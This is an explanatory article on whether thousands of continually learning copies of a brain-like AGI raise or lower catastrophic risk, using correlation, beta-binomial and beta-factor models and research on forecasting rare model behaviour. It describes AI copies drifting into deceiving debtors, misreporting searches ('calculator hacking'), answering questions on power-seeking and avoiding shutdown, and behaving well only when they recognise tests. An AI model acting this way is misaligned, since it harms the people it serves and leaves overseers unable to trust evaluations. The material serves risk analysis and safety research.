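# Many diverging copies of one AI: does the risk grow with their number, or does their diversity limit it?

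## What are diverging copies, and what do the two arguments claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could work through unfamiliar problems and complete long projects by itself, as capable adults and organisations do. Brain-like AGI is a proposed form of AGI that would learn and form its motivations on the same broad principles as the human brain, whether its programmers took those principles from neuroscience or found them independently. It would keep learning for as long as it ran. Because it would be software, its owner could start thousands of copies from a single trained state. Each copy would then learn from its own work, so copies that began identical would gradually come to differ in what they know, and possibly in what they value.

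People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that each extra copy adds a chance for something to go wrong, and that one dangerous copy may be enough. Others argue that copies that differ are unlikely to all go wrong at once, a protection that identical copies lack.

### The two-subsystem model

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, sets out the usual picture of brain-like AGI in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he began in 2022 and revised in 2026. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output starts out random and becomes useful only through learning. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely fix what it does. It runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem the signals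 that shape learning, above all reward. Byrnes points out that humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but squirrels end up burying nuts because their brainstem rewards it, while the human brainstem rewards things like social status.

The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, colleagues or professional reputation, but people care about these things, so something must connect learned concepts to innate drives. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors do this. They sit in the learning subsystem and learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Adam Marblestone, in an essay on the theory for the magazine Asterisk, uses laughter as an example. A baby laughs when someone tickles it because innate circuits have detected a hint of danger in a situation that is basically safe. Over the years, the assessor for laughter learns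 that much more abstract situations, such as a moment of social discomfort, predict the same reaction, so more things trigger laughter even though the innate rule hasn't changed.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write most of the steering subsystem, including the reward function, which determines how much reward the system gets and when. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, describes the reward function as a slot in the source code "in which they can put whatever they want". The slot could hold a drive to increase a company's bank balance or a drive to be kind, but the first would be much easier to write, since nobody yet knows how to write the code for kindness.

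Marblestone finds this theory persuasive but still calls it "far from validated in its details". Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and the school of cognitive science around Joshua Tenenbaum would probably reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The question about copies doesn't require the whole theory, only a system with a fixed source of reward and a part that never stops learning.

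### Why the learning never stops

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained and then deployed. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and deployment normally leaves them unchanged. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic as saying that, for its Claude models, every server loaded the same file from a frozen copy, and the file never changed. A fact that such a model picks up during a conversation affects its temporary activity but not its weights.

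A brain-like AGI would have no such boundary. Suppose it has learned that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. It would revise its model of the world until both fitted. It would use the same algorithm, with the same lasting effect, whether the conflict came up during training or two years later in a customer's office.

The owner could switch the learning off, but the system would then be something like a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and can't form new memories. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), observes that such people are not very employable for knowledge work, and expects the same economics to push language-model agents towards lasting memory. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance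 Initiative describes a frozen coding assistant that makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Letting the system learn, however, makes safety work harder. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for making an AI pursue what its developers intend assume one static base model. These techniques fit badly with a model that keeps changing.

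### Ten thousand copies, one year later

Suppose a company trains one brain-like AGI to the level of a skilled professional, tests it, finds nothing wrong, saves its state and starts 10,000 copies. This is the obvious commercial choice, because the company pays for the training once and can spread the cost over every copy. Each copy needs some time to learn its own job but doesn't have to repeat the original training. One schedules surgeries at a hospital, another collects overdue debts, and another books freight.

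In the first hour, all the copies have the same learned content and the same steering code. Suppose this code gives reward for, among other things, signs that the people in charge are pleased. A year later, the code is still the same in every copy, but the learned content differs. The hospital copy worked for people who were pleased when patients got treatment on time and when schedulers admitted delays early, so its assessors now predict reward when it considers reporting a problem. The debt-collecting copy worked for managers who were pleased by money recovered, and it dealt all year with debtors who promised to pay and didn't. Its assessors predict reward when it considers pressing a frightened person a little harder. The two copies will respond differently to the same hard-luck story, even though their reward functions are still identical.

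Beliefs can have the same effect. Herd gives the example of an agent that thinks about what "people" means, concludes that it includes some animals or some AIs, and stores that conclusion. The agent's commitment to being helpful and harmless to people keeps the same wording but now covers those animals or AIs too. He compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

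Divergence is the growing difference between copies that learn from separate experience. Value drift is a change in what one copy pursues, caused by learning after its start. Copies can diverge a great deal without worrying drift, since most of what they learn is local detail, such as which folder a hospital uses for its forms. They can also drift without diverging much. If the reward code favours some bad habit in nearly every job, all 10,000 copies may acquire it. Values might also pass from copy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) lists their spread through shared memory banks among the ways that language-model agents could change after deployment. Herd leaves open whether the end point of such learning depends on the path taken or follows predictably from the starting state. In the first case, 10,000 copies of one system could reach 10,000 different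 end points, and in the second they would all end up close to the same one.

### Learned differences and chance differences

Identical copies of a frozen model also behave differently from run to run, which is easy to confuse with divergence. A language model usually picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same request can lead to a careful action in one run and a reckless one in the next.

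Suppose a frozen model wrongly deletes a customer's files in one run out of 10,000. If 10,000 copies do one task each, about one deletion happens per round. Every copy has the same small chance of making this mistake, so the next deletion will probably come from a different copy. A developer can measure the rate for all of them by testing the original. By contrast, a learned difference stays in the copy that learned it. If the debt-collecting copy has come to treat deceiving debtors as acceptable, it will go on deceiving them, and no amount of testing on the saved original would reveal this, because the original never collected a debt.

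Repeated testing could in principle distinguish chance differences between copies from learned ones. Researchers would save the current state of two copies and put each through the same situation several thousand times, restoring the saved state before every run. If the copies take each action at about the same rates as each other, whatever difference people noticed in the field was chance. If the rates still differ, learning has changed something, though possibly only knowledge and not values. This would be hard to do for 10,000 systems that will have changed again by next week. Byrnes raises the problem for even a single brain-like AGI, because a firm that keeps pausing its system to re-examine it may lose out to a more careless competitor.

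Chance differences between copies can also become learned ones. One copy might happen to cut a corner, be praised for its speed, and learn to do it again, while another copy in the same job happens not to cut the corner and never learns the habit. So giving every copy the same work would not keep them identical.

### N, p, correlation and k

Let N be the number of copies, here 10,000. A dangerous copy is one whose values would lead it to cause serious harm if it could, so it may behave well only because it lacks an opportunity. Let p be the probability that any given copy becomes dangerous in the period considered. Nobody can measure p for a system that doesn't exist, so any value is for illustration. If p is one in a thousand per year, the expected number of dangerous copies after a year is N times p, which is ten.

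Correlation is how much one copy's becoming dangerous raises the probability that another does too. At a correlation of 0, finding one dangerous copy gives no information about the rest, and about ten of the 10,000 copies turn dangerous in a typical year. At a correlation of 1, no copy turns dangerous in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 do in the remaining year. The average is ten a year in both cases, but a safety team would prepare for them differently. A shared cause is one fault or event that can make many copies dangerous together, such as a flaw in the common reward code. Shared causes raise the correlation.

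Safety researchers face this problem in "defence in depth", the practice of stacking several protections so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. They note that stacking the techniques would add no protection if all of them failed under the same conditions. The same is true of copies meant to monitor one another.

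The threshold k is the smallest number of dangerous copies that can cause a catastrophe. It depends heavily on what the copies have access to, how quickly people notice trouble, and whether the other copies resist.

### The arguments as premises

The weakest-link argument runs as follows.

1. Every copy goes on learning, so each has some probability p, greater than zero, of becoming dangerous.
2. The copies learn from separate experience, so they do not all turn dangerous or stay safe together. (Disputed: how correlated the copies are.)
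3. One dangerous copy can bring about a catastrophe, so k is 1. (Disputed: how many a catastrophe needs.)
4. Therefore the probability of a catastrophe grows with N. If the copies are fully independent, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The diversity argument has a different shape.

1. People and the remaining copies can contain a few dangerous ones, so a catastrophe needs many at once and k is large. (Disputed: how many a catastrophe needs.)
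2. Separate experience gives the copies different values, so whatever turns one of them dangerous leaves most of the others as they were, and correlation is low. (Disputed: how correlated the copies are.)
3. If p is small and correlation is low, the number of dangerous copies stays near N times p, well short of k.
4. Therefore copies that differ are less likely to cause a catastrophe than the same number of copies that are alike.

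The two arguments disagree most clearly about k. If k is 1, any of the ten dangerous copies in the example could cause a catastrophe on its own. If k is in the thousands, those copies would cause ten incidents that the 9,990 sound copies could help clear up.

The weakest-link argument requires very little independence between copies, because adding copies adds some risk unless they always turn together or not at all. The diversity argument requires correlation so low that k copies practically never turn together. There is good reason to doubt this, since the copies share a trained state, a reward function and probably a stream of software updates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists reasons to worry about groups of similar AI agents, which can react in step to the same information, pass on shared errors and oversee one another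 poorly. It also cites findings that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Copies of one system start out far more alike than those models, so 10,000 different job titles are weak evidence of 10,000 independent sets of values.

The weakest-link argument compares many copies with few, whereas the diversity argument holds the number fixed and compares varied copies with uniform ones. Someone could therefore accept both, and recommend running fewer copies and making them differ. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, already proposes deliberate variety, with each leading AI company building many AIs on many different sets of values, partly to reduce risk. The combined recommendation fails if k really is 1, because variety then makes it more likely that at least one copy turns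 dangerous.

The diversity argument also assumes that p is small, which is easy to miss because the original in the example had passed its tests. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals are no help if none of them cares whether people flourish. Differences between copies protect people only if a good share of the copies are on people's side from the start. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have dangerous motivations by default, unless researchers work out how to prevent it. Copies of such an original would be dangerous before they learned anything on the job.

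## How fast does the chance of at least one dangerous copy grow?

Suppose the original is safe, and a copy can become dangerous only through what it learns on the job. Let each copy have the same probability p of becoming dangerous within a year, and let the copies be independent. One copy stays safe with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two copies both stay safe with probability (1 − p)², and N copies all stay safe with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case, at least one copy becomes dangerous:

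P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly exp(−Np). This gives an easier form:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − exp(−Np)

The chance depends almost entirely on the product Np, the expected number of dangerous copies. A thousand copies with a one-in-a-thousand chance each carry the same risk as a million copies with a one-in-a-million chance each. For p = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand per year, the numbers are:

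| Copies (N) | Expected dangerous copies (Np) | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At the top of the table, ten times as many copies bring almost ten times the chance of at least one dangerous copy, because 1 − exp(−Np) is close to Np when Np is small. The chance then grows more slowly because it can't exceed 1. It passes one half at about 6,900 copies and 99% at about 46,000. Going from 100,000 copies to 200,000 hardly changes the chance of at least one dangerous copy, but it doubles the expected number from ten to twenty, which matters if k is more than 1.

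People often use Np itself as the probability, which noticeably overestimates it once Np gets near 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and puts the daily chance of at least one harmful answer at approximately 1. The model would average one harmful answer a day, but if harmful answers occur independently, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. Np is still a useful upper limit, because the true chance can't exceed it even if the copies tend to fail together.

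Real copies wouldn't all share one value of p, since some jobs are more corrupting than others. The chance of at least one dangerous copy is then one minus the product of each copy's chance of staying safe. Suppose 9,990 copies each have a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming dangerous, and ten copies, which spend all day negotiating with hostile people, each have a one-in-20 chance. The chance of at least one dangerous copy is 46%, compared with 9.5% without those ten. A developer who examined 100 copies at random would have about a 90% chance of examining none of the ten.

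### Testing for one in a million

The formula can also be solved for p. If an owner wants to run 10,000 copies for a year and keep the chance of even one dangerous copy to 1%, p can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000), or about one in a million. With 100,000 copies, it can be at most about one in ten million.

To show that p is that low, a developer could run many test copies and find that none becomes dangerous. If p were one in a million, n copies would all stay safe with probability (1 − 0.000001)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3 million, so 3 million trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million. In general, ruling out a rate of p at that confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a paper on turning written requirements into formal engineering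 models, reports 604 trials without a failure, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. If each copy had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a fleet of 10,000 would have 50 dangerous copies on average.

For copies that keep learning, one trial is a year of realistic work followed by an examination of the copy's values. Three million trials would require a test fleet 300 times larger than the fleet the owner wants to run. If a single test copy turned dangerous, the owner would need about 4.7 million trials. If the examination detected only half of the dangerous copies, the owner would need 6 million trials with no dangerous copies found.

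A smaller test gives little assurance. If a developer runs 10,000 test copies for a year and all of them stay safe, p could still be as high as 0.0003 at the same 95% confidence. At that value, the next 10,000 copies would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous copy.

Developers of language models already face a version of this problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Because of this difference in scale, Dorman and Gillman, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

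Large samples help estimate p, but only up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If p were estimated at one in a million but were really 21 times higher, the risk for 10,000 copies would be 19% instead of 1%. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

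### Adding time

A fleet doesn't stop after a year. The simplest way to include time is to give each copy a constant hazard h, which means that a copy that is still safe has the same chance of becoming dangerous in each coming day, however long it has been running. One copy is then still safe after t years with probability exp(−ht), and for N independent copies:

P(at least one by time t) = 1 − exp(−Nht)

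When h is small, it is nearly equal to the yearly probability p. The risk depends on the total number of copy-years, so 1,000 copies running for ten years have the same chance of producing at least one dangerous copy as 10,000 copies running for one. The average wait for the first dangerous copy is 1/(Nh). If h is 0.0001 per year, that wait is a century for 100 copies, a year for 10,000, and about five weeks for 100,000. With 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one dangerous copy is 9.5% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten.

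To keep the total risk to 1% over ten years with 10,000 copies, an owner needs a hazard h of at most one in ten million per copy per year. Showing that h is below even one in a million would take 3 million copy-years without a dangerous copy, which is 300 years for a fleet of 10,000.

The constant hazard is the weakest assumption here. A copy's hazard might fall once it has settled into its job and has little left to learn, or rise as it moves further from the state its developers tested. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that competitive and evolutionary pressure may favour behaviour that helps a system persist or perform but makes it less aligned, which would raise the hazard. If the hazard for those 1,000 copies started at 0.0001 and doubled every year, the chance of at least one dangerous copy within five years would be 95%, against 39% at a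 constant hazard. A test lasting only the first year would give the same result in both cases.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a small sample

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare behaviour without millions of trials. They study one fixed model and many different queries. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Unlike a single pass or fail, this probability shows a developer how close the worst queries came to producing the behaviour.

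The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, suggests that minus the logarithm of this probability should shrink as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behavior about once in 9 million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 about once in 3,000. Minus the natural logarithm of the probability then falls from 16 to 8. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 succeeds about 2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 14%. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set and extrapolate it to the number of queries in deployment.

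The main experiment tested two Claude models and their base versions, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The extreme-value method, which fits a line to the highest scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates are the dangerous errors because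 they reassure a developer who should be worried.

They also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This is the at-least-one formula with a different probability for each query. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. Forecasts that used 1,000 queries to predict the risk in deployments of up to 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20. So when the forecast is 1%, the true risk could easily be 0.05% or 20%.

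Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a fleet of copies in different jobs. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model for a particular use, covering 21 fields such as sales and medicine. With each prompt in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work. None of their tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the evaluation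 queries always came from the same source as the deployment queries.

### Sampling from a model made unsafe on purpose

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, while Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. They first show that testing a single answer can miss much of this risk. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

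Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity while it runs to make it less likely to refuse, and sample answers from this altered model. Harmful answers are common in these samples, and they weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of how often the original model gives harmful answers, provided that the altered model can produce everything the original can. To guarantee this, they mix some of the original model back in, and they choose the mixture whose estimates vary least.

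The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It worked for flattery and invented facts as well as for harmful requests. Its lowest estimates are harder to trust. For one query it gave Phi-4 a probability of about 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 brute-force samples can't check. The estimates also depend on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

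The same paper found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. The risk measured for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk of similar queries, but measurements of many queries can still help forecast the worst case. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, again by raising the probability that one query stays below a danger level to the power of the number of queries. The forecast closely matched the results.

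Two other papers develop the same general idea in different ways. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, but those errors are still 100 to 1,000 times more common than one in a million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They find prompts that cause fairly bad behaviour, sample more prompts from that group, raise the threshold for bad behaviour, and multiply the fractions that pass each stage. If a tenth passed each time, six stages would reach one in a million. They tested the method on runaway length and repetition, and say the probabilities hold only for the artificial mix of prompts they defined, not for real use.

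### From many queries to many copies

Some of this would carry over to copies that have learned separately. After each test copy had worked for a year, a developer could run the same kind of repeated test that tells learned differences from chance ones, this time counting how often the copy takes a harmful option. A thousand test copies would give a thousand probabilities, and the developer could fit a line through the ten highest to forecast the worst of 100,000 copies. Each copy would take the place of a query or system prompt in Jones and colleagues' method. Because the forecast uses how close the worst copies came to causing harm, it could give a warning long before the developer had tested 3 million copies.

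But a query takes seconds, while a year of learning takes about a year, because a copy learns from customers and colleagues who work at human speed however fast the software runs. The test copies would also have to do the same mix of jobs, with the same sort of people, as the copies the owner later deploys. Even for chatbots, this condition is hard to meet. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for traffic like their sample, and new uses or new tools can change the traffic.

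Importance sampling carries over much less well. It works because a language model computes the probability of every word it writes, so researchers can calculate exactly how much more likely the altered model was than the original to write a given answer. Nobody can calculate the probability that a copy will have a particular year of experience. A developer could put test copies in unusually corrupting jobs and quickly find some that turn dangerous. This would be worth doing to see how copies become dangerous, but to estimate p, the developer would also need to know how common such jobs are in the real fleet. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about searching for bad prompts, that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

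A judge can read a harmful answer, but a dangerous copy that recognised a staged situation could pass every test in it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test and 5.4% of real conversations. If dangerous copies could tell tests from real use and chose to behave well in tests, they would score as low as safe ones, and the line through the ten highest scores would not account for them.

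Finally, all these methods assume that the model stays fixed and that a rate measured today will still hold tomorrow. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues showing that a model's overall harmfulness shifts with the random seed of further training on harmless material. A year of learning from different work could shift it further. The methods would need a fresh sample of copies each time the fleet had learned enough to change, and nobody yet knows how often that would be.

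## What changes when copies fail together instead of separately?

The formulas so far multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the copies become dangerous independently. That is probably false for copies that share a trained state and a reward function. Correlation changes the risk a great deal, but it doesn't change the expected number of dangerous copies, which stays at Np.

Each copy counts as 1 if it becomes dangerous within the year and 0 if it stays safe, so the number of dangerous copies, S, is the sum of these values. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another, and each copy's average is p, its probability of becoming dangerous. With N = 10,000 copies and p = 0.0001, S averages 1 at any correlation, so if dangerous copies come in large batches, the batches must be rare.

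Correlation needs an exact definition here. Statisticians write it as ρ (the Greek letter rho), and for two copies with the same p it is:

ρ = (P(both dangerous) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If each copy has probability p of being dangerous and the correlation between copies is ρ, finding one dangerous copy raises the probability that another is dangerous from p to p + ρ(1 − p). When p is 0.01%, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the second copy's probability about a hundredfold, to about 1%.

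### One expected failure, spread three ways

The arithmetic is easy when the correlation between failures is 0 or 1. For values in between, a common choice is the beta-binomial model, which toxicologists have used to describe the number of affected fetuses in animal litters. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori mention this use in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, along with others in computer storage and credit risk, where models that assume independence fit badly.

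Each year, the model draws one rate at random for the whole fleet, and each copy then becomes dangerous independently at that rate. The rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, nearly all of the distribution lies very close to zero, but a thin tail reaches rates of 1% and more, so most years are very safe and a few are bad.

Hisakado and colleagues show that if the first j copies have all stayed safe, the chance that the next one is dangerous is p(1 − ρ) / (1 + (j − 1)ρ). That chance is 0.0001 for the first copy, half that after 99 safe copies, and about one in a million after 9,999, because every safe copy is evidence that this is one of the good years. Multiplying the 10,000 copies' chances of staying safe gives a 95.5% chance that all of them do, so the chance of at least one dangerous copy is 4.5%.

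| N = 10,000, p = 0.0001 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 (beta-binomial) | Correlation 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of dangerous copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 1 | 63% | 4.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least 10 | 1 in 9 million | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least 1,000 | effectively zero | 3 in 100 million | 0.01% |
| Average number in years with at least one | 1.6 | 22 | 10,000 |

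Which case is most dangerous depends on k, the number of dangerous copies needed for a catastrophe. Independence gives the highest chance of catastrophe when k is one to three, and by a wide margin when k = 1. At k = 4, a correlation of 0.01 overtakes it, with a 2.8% chance against 1.9%, and gives the highest chance until k is a little over 300. Beyond that, full correlation gives the highest chance.

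Such a weak correlation matters this much because the fleet is large. Hisakado and colleagues' formula for the variance of S, which measures how widely S scatters around its average, rearranges to Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). For 10,000 copies, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 100, and even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles it. S typically differs from its average by about 1 dangerous copy at correlation 0, about 10 at 0.01 and about 100 at 1.

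Correlation also changes what can be inferred from an inspection. Suppose an inspector examines 100 of 10,000 copies, chosen at random, and finds exactly one that is dangerous. If the copies are independent, the other 9,900 should contain about one more. At a correlation of 0.01 in the beta-binomial model, they should contain about 50.

The reversal between small and large k has a parallel in reliability work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies systems built from several AI agents. Some are chains, which succeed only if every agent does its job. When the agents tend to fail together, a chain succeeds more often than the product of their separate success rates would suggest, because the failures fall in the same few runs. Other systems have spare agents, and there the same tendency makes failure more likely, since the spare is likely to be broken when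 it is needed. In one example, three agents each succeed 61% of the time, and two must succeed. The group fails in 33.8% of runs if the agents are independent, and in about 37% with the kind of correlation measured in the paper.

With k = 1, a fleet is safe only if every copy is safe. With a large k, it can tolerate many dangerous copies. An owner who believes that one dangerous copy could cause a catastrophe should therefore want the copies to be as alike as possible, with p held fixed, because the risk in the table is 63% when copies fail separately and 0.01% when they fail together.

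### The shape of the harm function

The harm H(n) that n dangerous copies cause may have a threshold, rise steadily, or depend on n in some other way. Whether correlation raises or lowers the expected harm depends on the shape of H.

If each dangerous copy steals about the same amount and none of them affects the others, H is a straight line. Expected harm is then Np times the harm from one copy, whether or not the copies' failures are correlated. If the first dangerous copy does most of the damage, for example by publishing a secret that the others could only publish again, each extra copy adds less harm than the one before, and H is concave. If dangerous copies help one another, each extra copy adds more harm than the one before, and H is convex.

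Correlation lowers expected harm when H is concave and raises it when H is convex. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Suppose, as in the beta-binomial model, that correlation arises because the whole fleet shares a failure rate that varies from year to year around p. In a year with rate q, the copies fail independently, and the expected harm is some function g(q). If H is convex, so is g, and the average of g over all years is at least g(p), the expected harm for independent copies. If H is concave, the inequality reverses.

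Suppose two dangerous copies can do something that neither could do alone, so that harm is convex, growing in proportion to the number of pairs of dangerous copies. A fleet of 10,000 copies contains about 50 million pairs. If each copy is dangerous with probability p = 1/10,000 and the correlation between copies is ρ, both members of a pair are dangerous with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The expected number of dangerous copies is 1 at any correlation, but the expected number of dangerous pairs is 0.5 at correlation 0, about 50 at 0.01, and about 5,000 at 1.

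This result doesn't depend on the beta-binomial model. *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (2016) sets out the general comparison, called the convex order. One uncertain quantity is below another in this order if the expected value of every convex function is no larger for the first than for the second. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) gives the well-known result that, for yes-or-no events with the same probability p, the number that occur ranks highest in this order when either all of them occur or none do. So full correlation gives the most expected harm for every convex H and the least for every concave one.

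If Np is below 1, the lowest pattern in the order is mutual exclusion, in which one copy becoming dangerous guarantees that no other copy does. The chance of at least one dangerous copy is then exactly Np, which is only slightly higher than under independence. For 1,000 copies, it is 10% instead of 9.5%. Copies of one system also have no obvious reason to exclude each other, so independence is the practical worst case for k = 1.

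A threshold catastrophe corresponds to an H that is zero below k and jumps to its full value at k. When k = 1, this H is concave over the whole numbers, and when k = N it is convex. For every k in between it is neither, so neither end of the order gives the worst case. A simple bound does. Every outcome with at least k dangerous copies contributes at least k to the average, so k times the chance of such an outcome can't exceed Np:

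P(at least k) ≤ Np / k

For the example fleet, the upper limit on the chance of at least k dangerous copies is 10% at k = 10 and 0.1% at k = 1,000. The chance reaches this limit if copies turn dangerous in batches of exactly k. Dangerous copies beyond k don't make the catastrophe more likely, and under full correlation there are 9,000 of them when k is 1,000. If the fleet instead consists of ten groups of 1,000, and each group turns dangerous all together or not at all, independently of the others, the chance of at least 1,000 dangerous copies is 0.1%. That is ten times the chance when the whole fleet turns together. With 1,000 teams of ten and k = 10, the chance is 9.5%, five times the beta-binomial figure. Full correlation is therefore the worst pattern only when a catastrophe needs the entire fleet, although it is far worse than independence when k is in the thousands.

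### The beta-factor model

Engineers studied this problem in systems with backup components long before anyone applied it to AI. A power plant may have two pumps where one would be enough, but a flood or an installation mistake can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and because of it a backup can reduce risk much less than it would if the pumps failed independently. The simplest way to account for it is the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failure probability comes from shared causes that disable every component at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect each component separately.

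Take the example fleet with β = 0.1. Of each copy's 0.0001 chance of becoming dangerous, 0.00001 comes from a shared cause and 0.00009 from its own experience. The chance of at least one dangerous copy is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001) × (1 − 0.00009)^10,000 ≈ 59%

Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 0.0001 chance of turning dangerous, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause that would turn all of them at once. The chance that at least one copy turns is then about 59%, a little below the 63% for independent copies. The chance that all 10,000 turn is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If the copies were independent, it would be 0.0001 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, a decimal point followed by almost 40,000 zeros. The shared risk hardly affects the chance of at least one dangerous copy, but it accounts for almost all the chance of a very large failure. Adding more copies as a safeguard doesn't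 reduce the shared risk, because the same cause affects them too.

Copies of one AI are more like redundant computers running the same program than like pumps. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the beta factor model to software in digital control systems. They define a common-cause failure as one that needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link through which the cause reaches more than one component. For copies of an AI, the coupling mechanism could be the reward code they all run.

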